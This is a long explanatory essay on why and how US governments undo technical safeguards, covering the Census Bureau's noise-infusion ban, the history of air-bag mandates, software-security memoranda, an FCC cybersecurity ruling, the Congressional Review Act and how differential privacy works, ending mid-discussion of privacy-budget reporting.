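# Why Governments Undo Technical Safeguards, and What This Means for AI Safety Rules

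## What a technical safeguard is, and the ways one can be undone

On June 4, 2026, the US Department of Commerce banned noise infusion, a method that the Census Bureau, which it oversees, had long used to keep people anonymous in published statistics. Statisticians make random changes to the data so that a table for a small town is harder to trace back to the households in it. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) requires the bureau to publish less detail instead, through rounding, grouping or ranges, and allows it to withhold figures only as a last resort. The order took effect at once and without public comment, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026).

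The census noise was a technical safeguard, meaning a protection built into a product, system or dataset because a government requires or has adopted it. Other examples are air bags and truck engines that lose power when their pollution controls stop working. These protections work through the design of the thing itself, so a speed limiter, unlike a speed limit, doesn't depend on the driver's obedience. The definition covers both protections that a government requires of private companies, such as air bags, and methods that it adopts for its own work, such as the census noise.

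A reversal is a political decision that repeals, suspends, postpones, narrows or stops enforcing an adopted safeguard. Political scientists call nearly the same thing "policy dismantling", which Gravey and Jordan (2016), in *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, define as the "cutting, diminution or removal of existing policy". They traced European environmental laws that governments or the European Commission had openly marked for cuts between 1992 and 2014. Many of those laws did not change and some became stricter, so a campaign against a safeguard should count as a reversal only once the safeguard has changed.

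### Who makes and unmakes a safeguard in the United States

When Congress, the national legislature, passes a statute on a technical matter, it often sets an aim and leaves the engineering to an agency, a specialised body in the executive branch whose head the president usually appoints. For example, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 directs the Secretary of Transportation to issue practicable standards that meet the need for safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency in the Secretary's department, works out what a car must contain and what crash it must withstand.

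Agencies act mainly through rules, also called regulations, which bind companies much as statutes do. To make or withdraw a rule, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and answers them before deciding, a process called notice and comment. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, reviews the more important drafts, including their estimates of costs and benefits, before the agency issues them.

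Presidents can also act alone through an executive order, a written instruction to the executive branch that needs no vote in Congress but cannot override a statute. Memoranda and internal orders, such as a department head's instructions to the department's own staff, rank below executive orders. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) explains that the census ban is an internal order and that such orders do not have to go through notice and comment. Some of these instruments are much easier to undo than others. A new administration could revoke the census order before the 2030 count, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

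If someone sues over an agency's action, a court can set the action aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. A court may do so when, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Judges are not supposed to replace the agency's judgment with their own.

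### The forms a reversal takes

One American car-safety rule was reversed in several ways within six years, a history that the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) describes. In 1972 the Department of Transportation required passive restraints for the front seats of all cars built after August 1975. These devices, either air bags or seat belts that attach to the door and close around the passenger, protect people in a crash without their having to do anything.

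The department first used a *postponement*, which delays a rule before it takes effect, when it put the requirement off for a year in 1975. In 1976 Secretary William Coleman ordered an indefinite *suspension*, which stops a rule from applying but leaves open its return. He had found the devices technically and economically feasible but expected widespread public resistance. His successor, Brock Adams, disagreed and issued a new requirement in 1977, starting with large cars of the 1982 model year. In 1981 a third Secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the matter, citing the car industry's economic difficulties. The department postponed the start by a year, and NHTSA then *repealed* the requirement, cancelling it altogether. By then the government had worked on passive restraints for more than a decade and issued some 60 rulemaking notices, and no full mandate had yet come into force.

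A repeal can remove a safeguard and also prevent the agency from bringing it back. In 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring a device that kept a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up, or even from accepting the device as a way to comply with the agency's rules.

*Narrowing* leaves the safeguard in place but reduces what it covers or requires. In 1997 NHTSA let car makers certify their air bags with a gentler test than the rigid-barrier crash it had required. *Loss of enforcement* keeps the rule on the books but removes the consequences of breaking it. In 2025 Congress did this to federal fuel-economy standards by cutting the fine for missing them to zero. Any tally of repealed laws therefore misses some reversals. Gravey and Jordan, for example, counted only changes to legislation, though they acknowledge that dismantling also happens in enforcement. They add that politicians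 often have a motive to hide dismantling from the people affected.

The last form is *removal of the finding or legal reading* that a rule depends on. The Environmental Protection Agency limited greenhouse gases from cars on the basis of its 2009 finding that those gases endanger public health and welfare. In February 2026 it withdrew both the finding and the limits. A later government that wanted the limits back would first have to restore their basis.

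### Why accuracy and cost are the usual grounds of attack

Technical safeguards are hard to defend because their drawbacks are immediate and visible. A car buyer pays for the air bag on the day of purchase, and a researcher who opens a census table with added noise sees altered figures. The benefit is a harm that does not happen, such as a neighbour learning what the family next door told the census, so nobody can identify the people who were spared.

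Research on natural disasters suggests how this affects politicians. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending with presidential election results in 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but, on average, not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about 15 dollars of later damage. One explanation they offer is that voters cannot observe how bad a flood would have been without the levee.

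Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the idea that voters do not care about prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, they surveyed Americans and found large majorities for more spending on prevention, even when it meant higher taxes or less relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures did. They suggest that voters may never hear what an incumbent has spent on prevention, whereas relief gets news coverage. Their findings are compatible with those of Healy and Malhotra, who measured how people voted rather than what they said they wanted. Healy and Malhotra studied only natural disasters, and Gilens and colleagues also covered epidemics, so applying either result to seat belts or census tables takes some caution. But if Gilens and colleagues are right, an official who maintains a safeguard may get no credit for it even from a public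 that wants the protection.

Judging whether a safeguard is set at the right level also takes expertise. The Data Foundation's explainer on the census order, *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026), separates two decisions that are easily confused. Accountable officials should decide how much risk to people's privacy is acceptable and how much detail the public should give up to reduce it, since these are questions of value. Statisticians should then decide which method reaches the chosen level with the least damage to the data. Because the mathematics is hard, technical staff tend to end up making the value choice as well, and people who discover this later may feel, with some reason, that they should have been consulted.

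These features explain why opponents so often question a safeguard's accuracy. Many safeguards deliberately give up some performance, so critics can point to a real loss. Census noise, for example, makes individual figures less exact. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) attributes the ban to concern that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Defenders have to respond with an estimate of disclosures that did not occur.

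Critics have a similar advantage on the other common question, whether the safeguard is worth its cost, because its benefits have to be forecast. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and in July 1980 it still expected them to save 9,000 more lives annually. In 1981 it said that it could not reliably predict even a five-point rise in seat-belt use, and that a cost of about $1 billion was therefore unreasonable. The estimated benefit had collapsed while the cost stayed the same, because the agency's forecast of other people's choices had failed. Its view of the technology had not changed, but it had assumed that 60% of new cars would have air bags, and manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, most of a type that owners could detach and leave off for good.

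Six causes recur when governments undo safeguards. Two are disputes over accuracy and over cost estimates. A third is a weak legal form, which lets one official cancel what another adopted. Governments also undo safeguards that inconvenience users, that one arm of government wants and another wants gone, or that lack defenders with a stake in keeping them.

### Telling a corrected mistake from a lost protection

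Some safeguards should be removed, or at least changed. The 1997 narrowing of the air-bag test is a good model of a justified reversal, because the government predicted its effects beforehand and measured them afterwards. The details here come from *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, a report for NHTSA (Kahane, 2006). The original test put an unbelted dummy in a car that hit a rigid barrier at 30 miles per hour. To pass, an air bag had to fill very fast, and some designs did so with enough force to kill a child sitting close to the bag. By late 1995, NHTSA had identified 30 deaths from air bags in otherwise survivable crashes. Statistical analysis also showed that air bags raised the overall risk of death for children up to 12, while lowering it for teenagers and adults.

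The manufacturers' association instead proposed a sled test at the same speed but with a more gradual deceleration, which less powerful air bags could pass. Before agreeing, NHTSA tested such bags and published its predictions. It expected deaths caused by air bags among children aged 1 to 12 to fall by 44%. It also expected that deaths among unbelted adults might rise by up to 16%, and that deaths among belted adults would change little. Kahane then checked these predictions against crash records up to 2004. Among children up to 12, air bags certified by the new test caused 83% fewer deaths in low-speed crashes than the first generation had. The overall risk of death for children in the front seat in frontal crashes was 45% lower. For drivers and older passengers, it did not change significantly.

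The 83% figure compares old and new air bags in the same calendar years, so it is not explained by parents moving their children to the back seat over that period. However, NHTSA was evaluating its own work, and the car industry, which stood to benefit, had asked for the weaker test. Both are reasons to examine the evidence closely, but neither settles whether the reversal was a mistake.

In 1981, by contrast, NHTSA repealed its requirement for automatic belts or air bags because it said drivers would detach the belts. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this alone could not justify dropping the whole requirement. The agency still considered air bags effective, so the obvious response was to disallow the belts, but it had not discussed requiring air bags alone.

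The Court split five to four on the automatic belts. Surveys had found that people with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as people with manual ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the cars also had ignition interlocks and their buyers were not typical. The majority accepted that the agency was entitled to make that judgment. But it faulted NHTSA for overlooking that an automatic belt, unlike a manual one, keeps working without further effort once reattached, so occasional users might well wear it regularly. The majority held that an agency may revoke a standard because of serious doubt about its benefits, but must explain the evidence it has and cannot just recite "substantial uncertainty". The four dissenters on this point thought the agency's explanation adequate, though "by no means a model".

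Later law requires somewhat less than the 1983 opinion might suggest. In *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2009), a case about swearing on television, the Supreme Court majority held that an agency need not prove its new policy is better than the old one. An agency can therefore lawfully remove a protection that worked, provided it has good reasons. It may sometimes also have to explain why it is setting aside facts it found earlier.

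The two car-safety episodes suggest a stricter test than the legal one, made up of four questions about evidence: (1) does experience show that the safeguard fails or does harm; (2) would repairing or adjusting it fix the problem; (3) did the government estimate beforehand how much protection would be lost, and address its own earlier findings; and (4) did anyone measure the result? The air-bag decision passes all four. The 1981 repeal fails the second and, in the majority's view, part of the third. The fourth can't be answered on the day of the decision, so any verdict on a recent reversal is provisional.

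The test has a limit, which follows from the Data Foundation's distinction between value and technique. A government may know that a safeguard works and still remove it because it cares more about something else, such as exact figures or cheaper cars. Elected governments are entitled to make such choices, but they should present them as trade-offs, with an honest estimate of what the public gives up. Whether officials must produce that estimate, or give any public reasons at all, depends a good deal on the kind of instrument that keeps the safeguard in place.

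## How the legal form of a safeguard sets the difficulty of undoing it

An American safeguard can rest on anything from one official's signature to an act of Congress. Undoing it usually takes the same people and steps as adopting it did, so a government can quickly drop a safeguard that it adopted quickly. The table ranks the main instruments from easiest to hardest to undo. The times are rough and exclude any lawsuit that follows.

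| Instrument | Who must act to undo it | Procedure | Usual time | What a court can review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal order or memorandum | Whoever now holds the office that issued it | A new order or memorandum | As little as a day | Legality and sometimes the reasons, if someone whom the change harms can sue |
| Executive order | The president | A new executive order | As little as a day | Legality, but not the president's reasons |
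| Agency's interpretation of a statute | The agency's head, or a majority of its commissioners | A new decision, usually without notice and comment | Weeks or months | The reading of the statute and the agency's reasons |
| Agency rule | The agency, usually with White House review | Notice and comment | Often a year or more | Legal authority, procedure and reasons |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president | Ordinary legislation, which usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate | Often years | Whether the repeal is constitutional |

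The Congressional Review Act upsets this ranking, because it lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule faster than the agency could repeal it.

### Memoranda and executive orders

The Commerce Department's order against census noise belongs in the top row, and so does a former federal requirement for software suppliers. In 2020 hackers broke into federal agencies through updates to network software made by SolarWinds. As the law firm Crowell & Moring recounts in *Software De-Simplified*, President Biden responded with an executive order in 2021, and the Office of Management and Budget carried it out in September 2022 through memorandum M-22-18. Companies selling software to the government had to attest in a signed statement that they followed certain secure practices, such as checking code for vulnerabilities before release.

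A second memorandum, M-23-16, followed in 2023. If a supplier could not attest, the agency had to ask the budget office for an extension to keep using the product, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The government received 110 sets of public comments on the attestation form and addressed them before finalizing it, as the law firm Wiley describes in *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk Based Approach*.

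None of this made the requirement harder to remove. On January 23, 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) rescinded both memoranda in two pages. Russell Vought, the budget office's director, wrote that M-22-18 had "imposed unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He added that it ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from tailoring their requirements. He cited no study or cost figure. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and adopt security policies that fit their own risks, but the attestation form is now optional.

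SAFECode, an industry body that promotes secure software development, did not find the attestation especially burdensome. It argued that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already and would only have to confirm this. Its main complaint was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's own framework for secure development. One attestation was valid for the whole government, so if each agency now writes its own form, SAFECode expects suppliers to spend more time on paperwork and less on security.

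That judgement may not hold for small suppliers, which would have had to build a security programme before they could honestly sign. SAFECode also offered no evidence that attestations had prevented any attacks, so Vought's word "unproven" is fairer than "burdensome". If the requirement had been a rule, the budget office would have had to invite and answer this argument before acting.

Executive orders are just as quick to revoke, though only a president can do it. President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. Days earlier, Biden had issued another order that added to the software requirements, and Trump removed those additions that June, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes. Courts can stop a president from breaking a statute or violating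 the Constitution. But the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president, so a judge cannot set aside an executive order just because its reasoning is poor.

Courts give an agency's memorandum less protection. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court still blocked the department from ending a programme that shielded about 700,000 people, brought to the country illegally as children, from deportation. The department had created the programme by memorandum and tried to end it the same way. The Court faulted it for ignoring how much people relied on the programme and for not considering whether to keep part of it. Few people have as strong a reason to sue over whether a software company signs a form.

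### A legal interpretation: the network-security ruling

An agency that wants to act fast without new legislation can also announce that an existing statute requires the safeguard. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone and internet companies, did this after Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-sponsored group, broke into at least eight American carriers. The press reported the intrusions in autumn 2024. The hackers may have spent months inside the systems carriers use for lawful wiretaps.

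The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to design their networks so that the police can tap a line when the law allows it. Under section 105, a carrier "shall ensure" that any interception within its "switching premises" takes place only with lawful authorisation and the involvement of one of its employees. In *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats*, adopted on January 15, 2025 and released the next day, the FCC majority read this as a duty to prevent all unauthorised interception, including by foreign hackers. They pointed out that early drafts of the bill had covered only lawfully authorised interceptions, and that Congress had dropped the limiting words.

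The majority wrote that a carrier was unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, requiring a second proof of identity at login and patching known flaws. The carrier would have to take these precautions across the whole company, because an intruder who gets in through an ordinary office system can move from there towards the wiretap equipment.

The commission issued this reading as a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of what the law means. The ruling took effect immediately, without public comment. The commission also proposed full rules that would require a much wider group of companies, including broadcasters, to certify each year that they had a cybersecurity plan. The proposal never appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so the public comment period never began.

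Five days after the vote, the presidency changed hands. Brendan Carr, one of two commissioners who had dissented, became chairman. In February three trade associations for wireless, cable and broadband companies asked the commission to reconsider. On November 20, 2025, it voted two to one to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposal, in an order with the same title, *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025).

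The new majority argued that CALEA lets the FCC enforce the rules it makes under the act but appears to leave enforcement of the act's own words to the courts, so the commission could not create a duty by interpretation alone. They also thought the January ruling was broader than the text. Section 105 covers interceptions within the switching premises, while the ruling extended to a carrier's entire network. And several federal appeals courts have held that "interception" means capturing a message in transit, whereas strong passwords also protect stored records.

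The majority also objected on practical grounds. They called the duty vague because it did not tell carriers which weaknesses to fix first, and inflexible because it applied equally to carriers of every size and level of risk. They preferred voluntary cooperation, citing carriers that had agreed to patch equipment faster, review who had access to their systems and share more information about threats. Carr added that no intelligence official had encouraged him to vote for the ruling in January, and that he had heard it would discourage cooperation.

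Anna Gomez, the one dissenter, replied that voluntary agreements give the FCC no standard to measure carriers against and no way to hold them to account. She noted that none of the existing cybersecurity requirements the majority listed had dealt with the weaknesses that Salt Typhoon exploited. She thought the plain words of section 105 did impose a duty to secure networks. If the problem was vagueness and a lack of public comment, the commission could have improved the ruling through notice and comment, as she had proposed, but her colleagues declined.

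The ruling was too broad, because the words "switching premises" must limit the duty somehow, but that is a better argument for narrowing the ruling than for dropping it. The majority's evidence that cooperation works came largely from a letter by the trade associations that wanted the ruling dropped, and they conceded that hackers were still exploiting some of the vulnerabilities. They did not estimate how much protection the country would lose. The loss may have been small, at least in the short run, because the commission had adopted no rules to enforce the duty.

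The Supreme Court had already made safeguards of this kind riskier in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which overruled *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) and required judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. For 40 years under *Chevron*, courts had accepted any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute, so an agency could move from one reasonable reading to another after an election. If the January ruling had reached a court, the judges would have looked for the best reading of section 105 without deferring to the FCC, and they would have treated the November reading the same way.

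A safeguard that depends on a bold reading of an old law is therefore more likely to be struck down in court than it was before 2024. But if a court endorses the reading, the safeguard becomes more secure, because the agency cannot simply adopt the opposite reading later. *Loper Bright* matters less where Congress has plainly left a choice to the agency, such as how much crash protection a car should have. In those cases, judges still ask whether the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned soundly.

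### A full rule: air bags and the duty to give reasons

To remove a full rule, an agency must repeat notice and comment and then be ready to defend its reasons in court. When the government repealed its 1977 requirement for air bags or automatic seat belts in 1981, the lawsuit mattered far more than the comments. Insurance companies, which pay for many crash injuries, sued over the repeal and won in *State Farm* in June 1983.

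The Court held that an agency must justify repealing a rule as it would have to justify a new one, because it is abandoning a course it had earlier judged best. The Court rejected the car makers' argument that a repeal deserved the same light review courts give to a decision not to regulate in the first place. The agency has to examine the relevant evidence and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". NHTSA failed this test because it did not discuss requiring air bags alone.

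In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), a case about swearing on television, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a change of policy does not in itself call for stricter review, though the agency must openly acknowledge the change. The agency must also explain itself more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have come to rely on the old policy. A safeguard can therefore become easier to defend in court as it ages. For example, once companies have redesigned their products around a rule, an agency must take their investment into account before repealing it.

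The *State Farm* decision sent the question back to the Department of Transportation without requiring air bags, and manufacturers could meanwhile keep selling cars with ordinary belts. In July 1984 Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new requirement for automatic protection, which began with some cars of the 1987 model year and covered all new cars from September 1989. The requirement would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed seat-belt laws that met federal criteria, but too few did.

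Manufacturers could still choose automatic belts instead of air bags until Congress intervened. A 1991 statute required air bags for both front seats in all cars built from September 1997, and in light trucks a year later. After that, no Secretary could drop air bags by rule. But Congress left the details of the crash test to NHTSA, so the agency could still allow corrections to the design of air bags, as it did by adopting a gentler test in 1997.

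### The Congressional Review Act

Congress can spare a new government the work of repealing a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, the process runs as follows, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*:

1. The agency sends its new rule to Congress.
2. Within 60 legislative days, meaning roughly days on which Congress is at work, a member introduces a joint resolution that disapproves the rule.
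3. The Senate can pass the resolution by a simple majority if it votes within the same period. Opponents cannot use the filibuster, the delaying tactic that normally takes 60 votes to overcome.
4. The House of Representatives passes the resolution too, and the president signs it.
5. The rule loses all force. The agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless Congress specifically authorises it.

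Congress does not have to explain its decision or show that it looked at the evidence, so nothing like the *State Farm* test applies. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act also bars courts from reviewing any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it.

The FCC lost an earlier set of safeguards under the Congressional Review Act. In October 2016 it adopted privacy and security rules that required internet providers to get customers' consent before using or sharing sensitive information such as browsing histories, take reasonable steps to secure customers' data, and report breaches. The Senate voted to cancel the rules by 50 to 48 in March 2017, the House agreed by 215 to 205, and President Trump signed the resolution on April 3, before most of the rules had taken effect. A resolution under the act can only cancel an entire rule, so members who objected to the consent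 requirement but liked the security provisions could not cancel one and keep the other.

How much the FCC may now bring back is still in dispute. In 2024 it published new requirements for telecom carriers to report data breaches. Industry groups, including the three associations that later opposed the network-security ruling, sued, arguing that the 2017 resolution barred the requirements. A three-judge panel of the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit rejected that argument in August 2025. It held that courts can decide whether an agency has broken the ban on reissuing a rule, as Mayer Brown's *Sixth Circuit Allows Congressional Review Act Challenge, But Rejects It* (2025) explains. It then compared the new requirements with the whole 2016 package and found that they matched only one part of it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). *Amicus Brief Ohio Telecom Association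 v. FCC En Banc* (2025), from TechFreedom, a think tank that supports the industry groups' case, treats the new requirements as substantially the same as the old ones.

That ruling no longer stands. On July 31, 2026, the full Sixth Circuit vacated it and agreed to rehear the case, *Ohio Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026), and it heard argument in October. Max Sarinsky warns in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Congress Disapproved an Omnibus Rule* (2026) that if the industry wins, agencies could be barred from reissuing any provision of a cancelled rule, including ones that no member of Congress objected to. Regulators would then have reason to avoid putting many safeguards in one rule. Still, by early 2021, two agencies had issued new versions of rules that Congress had cancelled, according to the Congressional Research Service.

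Congress used the Congressional Review Act only once in the law's first 20 years, in 2001. It cancelled 16 rules in 2017 and 2018 (often given as the total for 2017 alone), three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. According to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025 than in every* (2025), the total had reached 42 by December 2025, and Trump had signed 38 of the resolutions.

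The cancellations cluster after changes of government because presidents seldom sign resolutions cancelling their own administration's rules. If Congress adjourns before the 60 days are up, the full period starts again in the next session. A new Congress can therefore cancel rules from the last months of the old presidency, and a new president from the party that controls Congress will sign the resolutions. In 2025 this "lookback" covered rules that agencies had sent to Congress since August 16, 2024, five months before Biden left office.

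Rules that agencies finish late are in the most danger, but most of them survive. According to The Regulatory Review, Congress disapproved only two of more than 100 major rules from that period that had gone through White House review and had no court-approved deadline. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the article, ran the White House office that managed the timing, so he is judging his own work. Congress also cancelled five rules that advocacy groups had sued to obtain and whose court deadlines fell inside the lookback period. Those cancellations also barred the agencies from issuing similar rules.

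Finishing a rule early protects it only from being overturned under the act. The Biden administration finished its limits on greenhouse gases from cars in time to escape the act, but the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew them through its own rulemaking in February 2026.

Since 2025, Congress has also cancelled more than recent rules. Nine of that year's 22 resolutions cancelled decisions that agencies had not sent to Congress when they made them, because the agencies did not consider them rules. Three of the decisions allowed California to set its own vehicle standards, and six were plans for managing public land. For the land plans, members first asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, whether the plans counted as rules. It said they did, which opened the 60-day period, even for a plan from 2022.

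*The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, explains that Congress can also use the act to cancel guidance documents, policy statements and memoranda. The next official could always undo a safeguard in a memorandum. Now Congress might cancel it too, which would prevent a later administration from restoring anything substantially the same. The center advises agencies to notify Congress when they issue such documents, so that the period for cancelling them starts and runs out.

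### Statutes and treaties

Opponents of a statute usually need 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and a willing president to repeal it. A statute that undoes a safeguard, such as the 1974 ban on requiring seat-belt interlocks, is just as hard to repeal.

Congress can still weaken a statute by simple majority if the change affects federal revenue or spending, because certain budget bills are exempt from the filibuster. In 2025 it used such a bill to cut the fine for violating fuel-economy standards to zero. A statutory safeguard whose enforcement depends on fines or public funding is therefore easier to undo than other statutory safeguards.

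Treaties are harder to make than statutes but can be easier to undo. The United States joins a treaty only if two-thirds of the Senate consents, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the country would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences, and it left the following June. Members of Congress had challenged an earlier treaty withdrawal in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), but the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the president needed Congress's approval. However, if Congress has also written a treaty's protections into a statute, those protections remain in force at home after the president withdraws.

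## The census: how added noise protects people and what it costs in accuracy

The Census Bureau has two legal duties that conflict. The Constitution requires it to count the "whole number of persons in each State" every ten years. The counts must be accurate enough to divide seats in the House of Representatives, draw voting districts and allocate at least $675 billion a year in federal funds. The bureau must also keep people's answers confidential. Section 9 of Title 13, the federal census law, forbids publishing anything that would let a reader identify a particular person or business. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes accuracy and privacy as competing objectives, because under any given method of protection, increasing one reduces the other.

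*Differential Perspectives* (boyd and Sarathy, 2026; first published in 2022) recounts that federal marshals used to post census returns in the town square so that neighbours could spot mistakes. The government stopped doing this after 1840 because it made people wary of answering. Congress wrote confidentiality into law in 1929, but a statute overrode it during the Second World War, and officials used census data in the effort to intern Japanese Americans.

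### How exact tables give people away

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people from the 2010 census, or nearly 500 for each person. Most of the tables went down to the census block, the smallest area on the census map, which may have only one resident. Totals for such a block describe a single person, although the tables contain no names and statisticians long assumed that combining people's answers was a protection in itself.

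*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a block in Yankton, South Dakota, where the 2010 tables showed one resident. One table gives the resident's race as White, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. Together, the tables form an individual record that no single table contains.

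The same method works for larger blocks, though it needs a computer. Every published count is an equation that the hidden records must satisfy, and with enough equations only one set of records fits. For a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, the tables show 12 Black and 4 White residents, no Hispanic residents and one White man aged 67 to 69, among other counts. Only one set of 16 records satisfies them all. Someone who already knew the name, address and age of the man in his late sixties could therefore learn the race on his record. The computer scientists Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 that anyone with enough sufficiently accurate statistics about a database can rebuild it.

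The bureau had used other protections since 1970, when it began withholding some tables. In 1990 it came under pressure to publish figures for every block. Withholding would have left too many gaps, so it turned to record swapping, which it used through 2010. Staff exchanged the records of households that stood out in their area with those of nearby households that shared key characteristics, so some of the people in a block's tables lived elsewhere. Swapping is a form of noise infusion, which means the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses already contained deliberate errors. Publishing the details would have weakened the protection, so the bureau kept them secret, and users could not work out how much swapping had distorted their results.

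By 2010 the bureau's leaders worried that swapping was no longer enough. Executives told boyd and Sarathy that it was too late to build a new system, and that the leaders chose to reuse swapping because withholding tables would have revealed its weakness. In 2017 the bureau concluded that its older methods could not protect the 2020 census from known attacks, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022).

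### How differential privacy works

The replacement was differential privacy, which four cryptographers had introduced in 2006. It limits only what a person's own record adds to what a stranger could learn without it. Statistics can still reveal things about a person. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents gave their race as White alone in 2020, so a stranger can guess a resident's race with confidence even if that resident never answered the census.

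To define it, let M be the randomised procedure that turns records into published figures. Let D and D′ be any two versions of the database that differ in one person's record, and let S be any set of possible results. M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, in every such case,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The limit holds whichever of the two databases comes first, so one person's record can raise or lower the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and 2.7 when ε is 1. If ε were zero, the results would not depend on the records at all and would be useless.

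Suppose an attacker knows every resident's record except one, and thinks that person is equally likely to be over or under 65. After seeing the published figures, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure which is true if epsilon is 0.1, and 73% sure if epsilon is 1.

A simple way to meet the definition for a single count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Changing one person's record changes a count by at most one. If the noise has density (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|), changing the true count by one changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, and about 95% of errors are smaller than 3/ε, which is 3 people when ε is 1 and 30 when ε is 0.1.

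The population of the place does not appear in the formula, so the same noise matters far more in a hamlet than in a city:

| Epsilon | Standard deviation | Share of a hamlet of 50 | Share of a city of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 people | 2.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 14 people | 28% | 0.03% |

At an epsilon of 0.1, the hamlet's published population could easily be from 20 to 80, while the city's would nearly always be between 49,970 and 50,030.

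Each further statistic about the same people reveals a little more, and the epsilons add up. Ten counts at 0.1 each use a total of 1, which is why statisticians call the total a privacy-loss budget. Officials set the budget, which then has to cover every table. Unlike with swapping, the bureau can publish the method and the amount of noise without weakening the protection, as long as it keeps the random numbers secret.

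### The system used in 2020

The bureau's TopDown Algorithm is more complicated than the Laplace example. Its designers, Abowd and colleagues, write that it draws noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers, and adds it to counts at every level from the nation down to the block. It then adjusts the results from the top down so that lower levels add up to higher ones and no count is negative. The bureau makes its tables from the output, an artificial file with one record for each person and each housing unit.

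Some figures receive no noise, including each state's total population, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and student dormitories. Because the state totals are exact, the noise did not affect how many House seats each state received.

Gaussian noise cannot satisfy the definition above for any epsilon, because some extremely unlikely results are vastly more probable under one database than under the other. The bureau therefore measured privacy loss in a related unit called rho, and a committee of senior officials approved a rho of 2.63 for the redistricting data. To make this comparable with other systems, the bureau converted it into an epsilon of 19.61, with a failure allowance of one in ten billion, and announced that figure in June 2021.

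*Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) shows that the figure of 19.61 is misleading. Taken literally, it is alarming, because e^19.61 is about 330 million, a limit too loose to guarantee much privacy. But the bureau had converted the budgets for people (17.14) and for housing units (2.47) separately and added the results. Converting them together gives 17.44.

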